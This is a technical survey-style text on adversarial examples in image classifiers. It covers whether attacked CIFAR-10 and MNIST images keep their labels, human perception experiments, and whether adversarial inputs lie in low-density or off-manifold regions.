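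To get this estimate, the researchers also assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the participants never saw. This is optimistic, since people make some mistakes on any large set of tiny photographs. If people mislabelled 5% of these images, the estimated human accuracy would fall from 90.46% to about 86.8%. The assumption also hides possible changes of class, because an attack that fails to change the network's answer can still change how people classify the image.

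Even perfect human labels for those 7,371 images would not show how many norm balls contain an image of a different class. AutoAttack makes images to fool a network, not people, and the researchers state that their figures do not show how people would perform if attacked directly. On MNIST, people with a pixel editor found many class changes that an automated search had missed. No one has run the equivalent experiment on CIFAR-10 at this scale, so the study gives only a rough lower bound on how often the true label can change.

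The study also had only three participants, all of whom belonged to the research team and knew that they were looking at attacked images. They had to pick one of ten classes and could not answer "no class". GPT-4 labelled only 44% of the attacked images correctly, and a prompt that warned it about possible attacks raised its accuracy by about 5% in a preliminary test. A different panel would surely have produced a number other than 727, but it is hard to see how it could have recognised the original classes of the clearest deceptive images.

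### The predicted ceiling

The human estimate drew attention partly because it matched a prediction. Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was stuck slightly above 70% while clean accuracy was close to 100%. They trained more than 200 networks of various sizes on various amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. For synthetic images of perfect quality it reads

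L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters in the network and D the number of training images. Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms towards zero, but the 0.48 remains. The researchers converted losses to accuracies with a fitted straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. At a loss of 0.48 this gives about 89.8%, very near the human estimate of 90.46%.

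The match is less impressive than it first looks. A second formula, fitted to a wider range of data, leaves a loss of 0.52, which the same line converts to an accuracy of 86.8%. The accuracies used to fit the line come from an attack about one percentage point weaker than AutoAttack. The ceiling is also very far from any existing network. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, whereas training their best network took a little over 10^21.

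A network can score well on an invalid image if the change doesn't affect its output, as happened with the certified MNIST network. This leaves a gap in the researchers' argument that invalid images limit robust accuracy because people and networks must both fail on them, except by chance. If enough of the original photograph survives for a CIFAR-10 network to score well in the same way, its robust accuracy could exceed 90%, above the estimate for people.

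Networks are still well below the ceiling. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which surveyed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, lists MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 as the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% with a different type of network. The record has risen by less than two percentage points since the human study and is still about 15 points below the estimated human accuracy. If the new model's failures resemble the old one's, only about 28% of them involve invalid images.

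The 2024 study still appears to be the largest check of inherited labels at this limit. A smaller and much less formal check suggests the same thing. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, agreed with the attacker's intended class for two images attacked within 8/255. The note does not give the size of the audience. Two selected images can show that such changes exist, but not how common they are.

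### Noticing a change

The evidence from photographs is easy to misread because a perturbation can affect people in three ways, and only the third makes the inherited label wrong. They may notice that someone has altered the image. They may choose one answer slightly more often than before. Or they may see a different class when they look at the image properly.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether images had been adversarially perturbed, at limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but they detected those at 4/255 and 8/255 fairly often. Perturbations within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 are therefore not always imperceptible, although researchers often describe them that way.

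The visibility of a perturbation is still a poor guide to whether it changes the true class. Coloured noise over a photograph of a cat is obvious, but the photograph still shows a cat. Someone who sees only a deceptive image, however, may notice nothing wrong, because it looks like an ordinary, blurry picture of a dog. The change is obvious only beside the original picture of a horse.

Pixel norms predict neither effect well. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter argued this in 2018, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite the paper in support of their own findings. But the 2018 argument is about perceptual similarity, and two pictures can look different while showing the same kind of object. Establishing a change of class requires a further experiment with labels.

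### Swaying a judgement

Perturbations designed against ordinary networks can sway people, but the effect is small. Elsayed and colleagues showed people brief glimpses of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, with perturbations built to fool ten networks at once. When building the perturbations, they first passed the images through a filter that imitates the blurring of the human eye. Their limit was 32/255, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and large enough to notice.

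After each glimpse, flashes of random black-and-white patterns cut short further processing, and the participant chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. For comparison, the researchers flipped some perturbations upside down before adding them to the images. A flipped perturbation has the same size and overall texture but no longer lines up with the picture. Flipped perturbations changed the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

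People made more mistakes with the aligned perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports a difference in error rate of between 4 and 9 percentage points. But accuracy was lower with the aligned perturbation in only 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for every pair of classes they worked on.

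Another condition showed that the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to recognise. The researchers perturbed a photograph of a different subject, such as an aeroplane, towards "dog" or "cat" and asked people which of the two it showed. Neither answer was right, but people chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had fooled their participants rather than changed the true class, because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. This conclusion treats careful viewers' labels as the truth and hurried viewers as classifiers that can make mistakes. The researchers added that anyone who misled careful viewers would need a better source of truth than human labels, a problem the CIFAR-10 study later faced.

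Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 and removed the time pressure, letting participants view two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted. In one experiment, an attack had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to say which looked more like a cat, or which looked more like a truck, even though the photograph might contain neither. Their choices for the same pair changed with the question, so they were not merely picking the cleaner image.

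In three such experiments, each with almost 400 people, participants chose the version that the attack favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In the cat-or-truck type of experiment, they chose it 52% of the time even at 2/255, a size at which Redgrave and Czajka's participants almost always missed the perturbation. A network that the attack had not been designed for made the corresponding choice 85.3% of the time.

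A perturbation can slightly influence which omelette people pick as looking more like a cat, even if they would still call the image an omelette. A 52% preference therefore does not mean that 2% of the images had changed class. When the researchers showed single images and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors even at 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

The form of the question can also inflate agreement between people and networks. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement on adversarial images was weak and varied greatly from person to person and from image to image. Some of the agreement came from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled the choice of images and answer options. This is a reason for caution about any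 experiment that offers a short list of answers, including the lecture demonstration.

### Changing what people see

Perturbations made against robust networks can have a much larger effect than those made against ordinary ones. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared the two using four versions of the same network design, one ordinary and three adversarially trained under the l2 norm at limits of 1, 3 and 10. Each version guided attacks on the same photographs, so differences in the results come from the networks, not the photographs.

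The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, without the flashing patterns that Elsayed and colleagues had used. The person then chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The researchers corrected for inattention by measuring how often each person misidentified a plain blue circle or triangle. They varied the l2 size of the perturbations but focused on sizes up to 30, because they had estimated that random noise up to that size does not change people's answers.

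At a size of 30, perturbations from the ordinary network had little effect. With perturbations from the network trained at a limit of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Some of those images may have become unreadable, so the researchers also ran targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen category. People then picked the attacker's category 60% of the time, while random guessing among nine options would give 11%. The ordinary network's targeted attacks had no such effect.

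Blending the photograph with one from the target category did not work either. The typical distance between two photographs was about 130, so a step of 30 covers less than a quarter of the way, and the original object still dominates. Random noise fails because it spreads its 30 units over 150,528 colour values without regard to the picture, so almost none of the change goes into the edges and textures that people use to recognise an animal. An attack on a robust network puts the same amount of change into those edges and textures.

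The kind of network matters because an ordinary network responds to faint patterns that people hardly see, and an attacker can exploit these without visibly changing the object. Adversarial training makes a network less responsive to such patterns. The attacker then has to alter features that the network still uses, and people seem to use many of these as well. Bartoldson and colleagues describe attacks on their robust network that altered edges, textures and colours in the important parts of the picture. But more robustness did not always strengthen the effect. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, the network trained at a limit of 10 produced less effective disruptions than the one trained at 3.

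A perturbation of size 30 is large by the standards of robustness tests. It changes the values in one of these photographs by nearly 20/255 (root mean square). If an attacker moved every value by 8/255, the l2 size of the change would be only about 12. The experiment shows that a norm can be a poor guide to what people see, but its figures of 90% and 60% do not apply to the usual l-infinity limits. The effect does begin at smaller sizes, since in the targeted attacks people first chose the attacker's category more than 10% of the time at a size of about 9.

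Viewing times were brief, as in the earlier experiments. But the disruption remained largely the same when the researchers varied the time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so haste does not seem to be the main cause. Participants in the CIFAR-10 study had as long as they liked and still saw the wrong class in the deceptive images.

The two groups describe this kind of result in opposite ways. Gaziv and colleagues write of "bugs" in human vision, which suggests that the picture still belongs to its original category and that people are mistaken. Bartoldson and colleagues consider the label wrong and the image invalid. The experiments can't settle this, because the groups disagree about whether human labels or inherited labels determine the true class.

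The CIFAR-10 study is evidence against using a robust network's new answer in place of a panel of people. Of the 2,629 images that changed or defeated the network's answer, 1,902 were still valid, so most of the network's failures were ordinary mistakes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers. The pictures were new, not small changes to photographs, so the experiment does not test whether a slightly changed photograph keeps its label.

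Each of the four networks predicted people's choices at close to chance, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The design forces the average to be about 50%, because every human choice agrees with one network of the pair and contradicts the other. Seventeen other robust networks, which had no part in making the pictures, provide a more informative comparison. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust networks evidently share some features with human vision, but not enough for their answers to replace human labels.

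The norm ball around a photograph of a horse contains the same images whichever network is tested. If one of them looks like a dog, the label inherited from the photograph is wrong for that image, whatever the classifier. The choice of network affects only which images an attack finds. An attack on an ordinary network will usually stop at a pattern of faint noise long before it reaches the image that looks like a dog, while an attack on a robust network is more likely to reach it. Checking the labels of images that fooled an ordinary network can therefore make the limit seem safer than it is, and the problem is likely to become more visible in benchmark results as networks improve.

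## Do adversarial examples lie where natural data are rare?

The small adversarial perturbations that fool an ordinary network rarely change what people see, but they usually produce an image that no camera or pen would make. Researchers have checked that these images are improbable by using models of image probability and a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. But random noise of the same size also moves images away from the data, and it reduces accuracy far less. Adversarial examples can also be as probable as any other inputs. So rarity alone does not explain adversarial examples, and it is also hard to measure.

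### Three meanings of "low density"

"Where natural data are rare" can refer to the true distribution D, the training sample or the data manifold. Suppose one writer in a million adds a loop to the corner of a 4. Looped 4s have low probability under D, but a large enough labeled dataset would include some.

A gap in the training sample is a region that has some probability under D but happens to contain no training images. If some other style accounts for one digit in 60,000, a training set of 60,000 random digits has about a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A second training set of the same size might contain several.

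The EMNIST character with one altered background pixel is off the manifold. Natural data never produce it, however many images researchers collect.

| Meaning | Would more natural data fill the region? | Does D determine the label there? |
|---|---|---|
| Little probability under D | Yes, but slowly | Yes |
| Gap in the training sample | Yes | Yes |
| Off the data manifold | No | No |

Density also differs from the total probability of a set of inputs. A set can have a tiny total probability because it is small, even if the density at each of its points is ordinary. A test set will then almost never include any of those inputs, although they do not lie in a low-density region.

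### Evidence that attacks leave the data

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the manifold, which are hard to find by random sampling around an image. On MNIST, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full range of a pixel value. The digits were hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

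*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) conjectured that adversarial examples have extremely low total probability but are dense in the way the rational numbers are, so that one lies very near almost every test image. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) shows that such a classifier is possible, using the example of one that gives the correct sign of every irrational number and the wrong sign of every rational one. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test, yet there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every test point. The paper objects that nobody had explained why training a network would create such pockets. The analogy also doesn't show whether adversarial examples lie where natural data are rare, because rational and irrational numbers occupy the same stretches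 of the line.

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed and directly tested the claim that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie in regions where the training distribution has little probability, so the classifiers saw few training examples there. This would also explain why an image made to fool one network often fools another, since networks trained on the same data lack examples from the same regions. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that a fairly large share of adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on a separate half of MNIST. Gaps that arise by chance would differ between the two halves, so they are unlikely to be the main cause, but both halves would have few or no examples from regions where the distribution has little or no probability.

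To estimate the density, Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. This model goes through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the values before it. Multiplying the probabilities of all the values gives the likelihood of the whole image. The researchers then attacked a network with 92% clean accuracy, using four methods and a limit of 8/255, and compared the likelihoods of the attacked images with those of the training images:

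p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

Here N is the number of training images and T is the number of training images whose likelihood is no higher than the new image's. An image less likely than all 50,000 training images gets a p-value of 1/50,001. If new images come from the same distribution as the training images, their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. This was nearly true of clean test images. The p-values of attacked images were spread unevenly, though the deviation was smaller for the two attacks that make the smallest changes.

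Random noise within the same limit also lowered the images' likelihood and, by this test, pushed them outside the training distribution. But the network still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 0% under the strongest attack. Moving an image outside the training distribution is therefore not enough to cause a mistake, and the direction of the change also matters.

Song and colleagues also tested a defence that moves attacked images back towards likely ones. It changes each colour value by up to 16/255 to make the image more likely under the PixelCNN, then passes the result to the unmodified classifier. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, this raised accuracy from 0% to 46%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 85%. The improbable patterns evidently contributed to the mistakes. It is less clear how much protection the method gives, because most of the attacks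 targeted the classifier without the purification step. The researchers did try to attack the whole system, but the gradients that guide such an attack vanished in the very deep combined network, so the failed attempt does not show that no successful perturbation exists.

The same idea still guides this type of defence. *NAPPure* (2025) describes typical purification methods as treating perturbed images as samples that have left the manifold, and says that most now use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These models estimate the score, which is the gradient of the log density:

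s(x) = ∇ log p(x)

For a bell curve centred at 0 with standard deviation σ, the score is −x/σ², so its size grows with distance from the centre. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the size of the score, or score norm, to estimate how far an image has moved from the clean data. On one batch of CIFAR-10 images, the norm rose steadily as the perturbation limit increased from 0 to 8/255. Yoon and colleagues showed in 2021 that score norms can separate adversarial images from clean ones.

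The score norm is an imperfect measure of low density, though. At the lowest point between two peaks, the density is low but its slope is zero, so the score norm is zero too. Diffusion models also learn the score by being trained to recognise added noise, so they may well react to harmless noise much as the PixelCNN did.

*GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar departure inside vision-language models, which represent images and text as lists of numbers called embeddings. The embeddings of attacked images extended further in directions that clean embeddings rarely use. This finding concerns how a model represents attacked images, so it doesn't show whether those images could occur naturally.

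### Measuring the distance to a known manifold

A likelihood model can be wrong about natural images, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew. FONTS contains the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, resized and rotated by random amounts. Once the letter and typeface are fixed, six numbers determine the image, and a program can search for the six that produce the image closest to an attacked image. The distance between the two images shows how far the attacked image is from the manifold.

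The researchers attacked the letters under the l-infinity norm at 0.3, stopping as soon as the prediction changed. For almost all of the 4,377 resulting adversarial examples, the closest image on the manifold was the original letter. This means that the perturbation ran almost at right angles to the manifold. To see why, split the perturbation into a part t along the manifold and a part n perpendicular to it:

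‖δ‖₂² = ‖t‖₂² + ‖n‖₂²

For a small perturbation, the manifold is nearly flat, so the distance to it is about ‖n‖₂. The reported distance was essentially equal to ‖δ‖₂, which means ‖t‖₂ was close to zero.

The true manifold of EMNIST is unknown, so they approximated it around each image with the flat space spanned by the differences between that image and 50 close neighbours. The 3,837 adversarial examples again appeared to leave the manifold almost at right angles.

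However, a random perturbation would also be nearly at a right angle to the manifold, so the angle confirms that attacks leave the manifold but does not distinguish them from harmless noise. These images have 784 pixels, and a random direction in 784 dimensions has on average 50/784, or about 6%, of its squared length inside a given 50-dimensional space. Its distance from that space is therefore about 97% of its length. For the six-dimensional manifold of a FONTS letter, the figure is over 99%.

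In *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele consider a well-trained classifier whose loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold of natural data. If the loss is constant there, it has no slope along the manifold, so its gradient can only point away from the manifold. An attack that follows the gradient therefore leaves the manifold in the direction that increases the loss fastest, whereas random noise leaves it in a direction that probably has little effect on the loss. The argument weakens where the classifier still makes mistakes on natural data, because the loss is not constant there.

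### Why there is so much room off the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attribute the ease of these attacks to codimension, the number of dimensions of the surrounding space minus the number of dimensions of the data manifold. A sheet of paper in a room has codimension 1, so only one line through each point is perpendicular to it. A two-dimensional sheet in a 784-dimensional space has codimension 782. A classifier can be right at every point on the sheet and still be wrong very close to it, and each extra dimension of the surrounding space gives an attacker another perpendicular direction in which to leave the sheet.

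To resist perturbations of size ε, a classifier must be right throughout a tube that contains every point within ε of the manifold. The tube has as many dimensions as the whole space, even though the manifold has few. Adversarial training works on norm balls around the training images, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that these balls may fill very little of the tube. For a two-dimensional sheet of area A in d dimensions, with m training points and the l2 norm, their bound simplifies to

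share of the tube covered ≤ 2πε²m / (dA)

Suppose the data lie on a two-dimensional sheet of area A in d dimensions, and the sheet does not bend too sharply for the chosen ε. A ball of radius ε around each of the m training points cuts a disc of area πε² out of the sheet. If there are enough training points for the discs to add up to the area of the sheet, so that mπε² = A, the balls fill at most 2/d of the tube of points within ε of the sheet. This bound is two thirds in three dimensions but only 0.26% in 784 dimensions, where ten times as many training points would raise it only to 2.6%.

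Almost all of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies near its outer edge. A ball centered on the sheet is widest there and narrows to a point at distance ε from it, so balls that cover the sheet still leave most of the outer edge, and therefore most of the tube, uncovered.

This shows that being right inside the balls guarantees very little about the tube as a whole, though an adversarially trained network may still extend what it learned to the rest of the tube. A nearest-neighbour classifier extends labels well beside a flat sheet, because moving straight off the sheet increases the distance to all of its training points and the nearest one usually stays the same. For two parallel k-dimensional sheets, one per class, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a method guaranteed to be right only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as a nearest-neighbour classifier,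 which is more than a thousand times as many when k = 20.

The framework also needs labels for points that D never produces. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give every point in the tube around a class's manifold the label of that class. These labels are consistent as long as the tubes of different classes do not overlap, but they are still inherited, now from every natural image instead of only those in a dataset.

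### Mistakes on the data themselves

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found adversarial examples that lie on the data manifold. They introduced the concentric-spheres task (500 dimensions, radii of 1 and 1.3) that Jacobsen and colleagues later used to study invariance. Each sphere is a data manifold on which D is uniform, so no point on a sphere is rarer than any other.

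A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. An attack still found errors. It takes a small step to increase the loss, rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, and repeats. The rescaling keeps the point on its sphere, so its true class cannot change. On the inner sphere, the errors were an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

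A theorem in the same paper explains how errors can be rare but still close to typical points. If the errors make up a fixed share of the sphere, they are furthest from a typical point when they form a single cap around one pole. On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface is about 1.27 from a point on the equator. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, whichever pole one chooses, because each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√500, or about 0.045. A cap with 1% of the surface therefore starts at a height of about 2.33 × 0.045, only about 0.10 from the equator. On average, the errors of any classifier with a 1% error rate on this sphere can't be much further away than that.

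A simpler network shows where the errors come from. In suitably rotated coordinates z, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "inner" if the result is below 1. On the inner sphere, the squares add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the α values. The network is right everywhere on both spheres only if every α lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than 300 of the 500 values were outside this range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the values that are too high and those that are too low largely cancel out. An attacker can instead concentrate the length on coordinates whose α is above 1. That takes an unusual combination of coordinates, which is why random tests miss the errors, but the density at such a point is the same as everywhere else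 on the sphere.

With unlimited training data, the same network learned 500 correct values, so the limited sample partly caused the errors. But the errors did not come from isolated gaps in the sample, because almost every test point lies in a gap. Even with about 25 million training points on the inner sphere, the nearest one to a new random point is typically about 1.2 away. The networks still classified 20 million test points correctly.

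*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) concludes that the spheres falsify the claim that adversarial examples must lie in low-density regions. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, but it doesn't show how attacks on images usually work. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that Gilmer and colleagues undersampled the spheres. The spheres also have codimension 1, which gives an attacker far fewer directions off the manifold than natural images probably do.

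Gilmer and colleagues found a further difference. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of MNIST digits and lay at an average l2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The sphere theorem implies that errors must be close unless they are extremely rare. On MNIST, however, the geometry would allow errors to be about five times further away than they are, so something about the trained network must account for the rest of their closeness.

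They also argued that nothing about an adversarial example on the spheres shows that it came from tampering, since most errors are close to some correctly classified point. *Understanding the limitations of conditional generative models* replies that an attack can leave the true density unchanged and still be detectable. Some classifiers estimate a separate density for each class. Such a model can flag a misclassified point if it gives the point a low likelihood under every class, even when the point is typical of the real data.

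### Attacks that stay on the manifold of images

Stutz and colleagues looked for such errors in images. Their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example, for an original image with label y, requires both

f(x\*) ≠ y

and

p(y | x\*) > p(y′ | x\*) for every other class y′

The classifier must give a different answer while y remains the most probable class under D. For FONTS, the attack varies the shift, shear, size and rotation of a letter instead of its pixels. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of faces), the researchers trained generative networks that turn a short list of numbers into an image. The attack changes each number by up to 0.3 and generates a new image. It might remove the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas the changes made by an ordinary attack look like random noise.

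On-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, but they existed in all four datasets. The researchers consider them generalisation errors, or mistakes on new data from the same distribution. To test this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except against adversarially trained networks. The link between test error and on-manifold errors was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less like real test images.

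These results explain why *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues that leaving the manifold doesn't fully explain adversarial examples. They also suggest that collecting more natural images reduces on-manifold errors but does little about off-manifold ones. Even so, a low test error doesn't rule out on-manifold errors. On the spheres, 20 million test points revealed none, but an attacker found them near typical points.

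The method of keeping the label fixed is less secure than on the spheres. Stutz and colleagues train a separate generative network for each class and assume that everything the network for 8s produces is an 8. That ensures that the image could come from class 8, but the definition requires 8 to be the most probable class. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x\*) = p(x\* | y) p(y) / p(x\*)

so one must also know how likely the image is under every other class. FONTS shows how the two can come apart. The dataset includes both H and I and allows rotations of up to 90 degrees. An H on its side can look just like an I with serifs, and the H might be the less probable of the two. A classifier that answers "I" would then be right, but the attack would count it as wrong. The limit on the changes makes this unlikely for most starting images, though not for an H that is already nearly on its side.

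Learned generators can also introduce label errors. If one trained on 8s produces an image that is no longer an 8, the attack still labels it 8. The researchers note that some of their generated images, including an irregular A, are strictly speaking not on the true manifold, and that the generator's quality clearly limits the results on faces. The on-manifold attack therefore assumes that the generator preserves the label, instead of assuming that the norm ball does.

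### Can density settle the question?

Measuring the density at each adversarial example avoids the need for manifolds, but the results can be badly misleading. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow assigned the house numbers far higher likelihoods than new CIFAR-10 images, although it had been trained only on animals and vehicles. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 test images 3.46, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 colour values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, or a factor of roughly 10^990 in likelihood.

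Models trained on Fashion-MNIST likewise gave higher likelihoods to MNIST digits. Models trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images, so the effect is not simply that unfamiliar images get higher likelihoods. PixelCNNs also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, and its p-value test flags unusually low likelihoods, so house numbers would pass easily.

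This does not overturn the result that perturbations lower the likelihood, because Song and colleagues compared images with slightly altered versions of similar images. A model can be right about such small differences while misjudging a completely different kind of picture. Such misjudgments make a high likelihood poor evidence that an image resembles the data. Song and colleagues also noted that their model detects changes that lower the likelihood much more easily than changes that raise it.

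The problem would remain even with better models, because a point can have high density and still never be observed. In a bell-shaped distribution with 3,072 independent dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, where it is about 10^667 times the density at a typical draw. But random draws almost never land near the centre. They lie about 55 away from it, because there is far more volume at that distance.

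Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, identify a deeper difficulty, which remains even if the model knows the true density exactly. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates that describe the data. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. Values near 0 then seem rare, since the density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9. Now record the same data as u = x². The probability that u is below some value c is the probability that x is below √c, which is (√c)² = c. So u is uniform, and its density is 1 everywhere. The general rule gives the same answer:

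p(u) = p(x) / |du/dx| = 2x / 2x = 1

The observations are the same, and anyone can recover x from u, but the density is now equal at the two points where it had differed by a factor of nine. With v = x⁴, the order is reversed. The density of v is 1/(2x²), which is 50 at x = 0.1 and about 0.6 at x = 0.9.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in any number of dimensions, if the true density is positive throughout a convex region, one can choose coordinates that give points in that region almost any densities. In practice, an image's pixel values already depend on the camera and later processing, and the same picture can be stored in a compressed format with different coordinates. Whether an adversarial example has a low density can therefore depend on how the image is stored.

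A norm ball also depends on the choice of coordinates, since equal steps in x are unequal steps in u. Robustness research already measures perturbations in pixel values, so it would be consistent to measure density in them too. That choice makes density comparisons definite, but it gives no reason to think that low density in pixel values causes mistakes or makes a label doubtful. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating the comparison openly, for instance by dividing the data density by the density of a specified background distribution. This ratio is the same in all coordinates because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

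The most probable class does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies p(x, y) and p(x) by the same factor, which cancels out of p(y | x). An input's label can be certain even when its density is very low, as with a 4 drawn with a loop that only one writer in a million adds.

A point off the manifold also stays off it under a smooth, reversible change of coordinates, although the right angles that Stutz and colleagues measured may change. But an exact manifold is an idealisation. Le Lan and Dinh note that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere. The altered EMNIST character would then have a most probable class, because each class could produce it with some tiny probability. If the noise is very small and equal in all pixels, that class is usually the one with the nearest noise-free image in the l2 norm. A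 different assumption about the noise could give a different label.

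## What does a failure on a low-density input show?

What a failure on a low-density input shows depends on whether the input has a right answer. If people can easily read a digit on a grey background and a model misreads it, the model has chosen the wrong label. If a model is 90% sure that an image of static shows a cat, its mistake is the high confidence, since no other class would have been right either. We can't determine which case applies from the input's low density alone, or from its distance to a labelled image.

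### Distance and density

A norm measures an input's distance from a single known image, while density depends on how often the data distribution D produces similar inputs. Neither distance nor density determines the other, so there are four combinations. In the table, an input is near if it lies within the perturbation limit of a labelled image, and low-density inputs include those that D never produces.

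| Input | Example | Right answer | Who can supply it | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, high density | A handwritten 8 with a slightly shorter tail | The most probable class, usually that of the known image | People, or D itself where researchers know it | An ordinary mistake that random testing missed |
| Near, low density | A photograph of a cat plus a faint pattern of noise | The class people see, usually the original one | People | The model responds to changes that people ignore |
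| Far, high density | A new photograph of a cat | Its class | People | An ordinary test error |
| Far, low density | A bicycle covered in feathers, or static | The class people see, or no class | People, if they may answer "no class" | Poor generalisation if there is a class, unjustified confidence if there is none |

An input can be both slightly perturbed and low-density. Examples include the EMNIST character with one altered background pixel and most ordinary adversarial images. The errors on Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres were close to correctly classified inputs but were not in a low-density region.

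The boundaries between the rows are not sharp, since distance depends on the norm and density on the coordinates. In the two near rows, the class may also have changed, as it did for some MNIST digits at 0.3, in which case an apparent failure may be a correct answer. Elsayed and colleagues point out that if human answers define the right answer, adversarial examples for humans are impossible by definition.

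### Rare digits that people can still read

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, looked for valid images on which adversarial training gives little protection. They call an image a blind spot if it is far from the training examples and the model classifies it correctly, but a small perturbation changes the model's answer. The attacker first moves a test image into a blind spot, then perturbs it.

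For the first step, they changed the contrast and brightness of MNIST digits:

x′ = αx + β

Their pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5. An α below 1 reduces the contrast, and a positive β brightens the image. They then attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, counting only digits that it had classified correctly:

| α | β | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success, limit 0.3 | Attack success, limit 0.3α |
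|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

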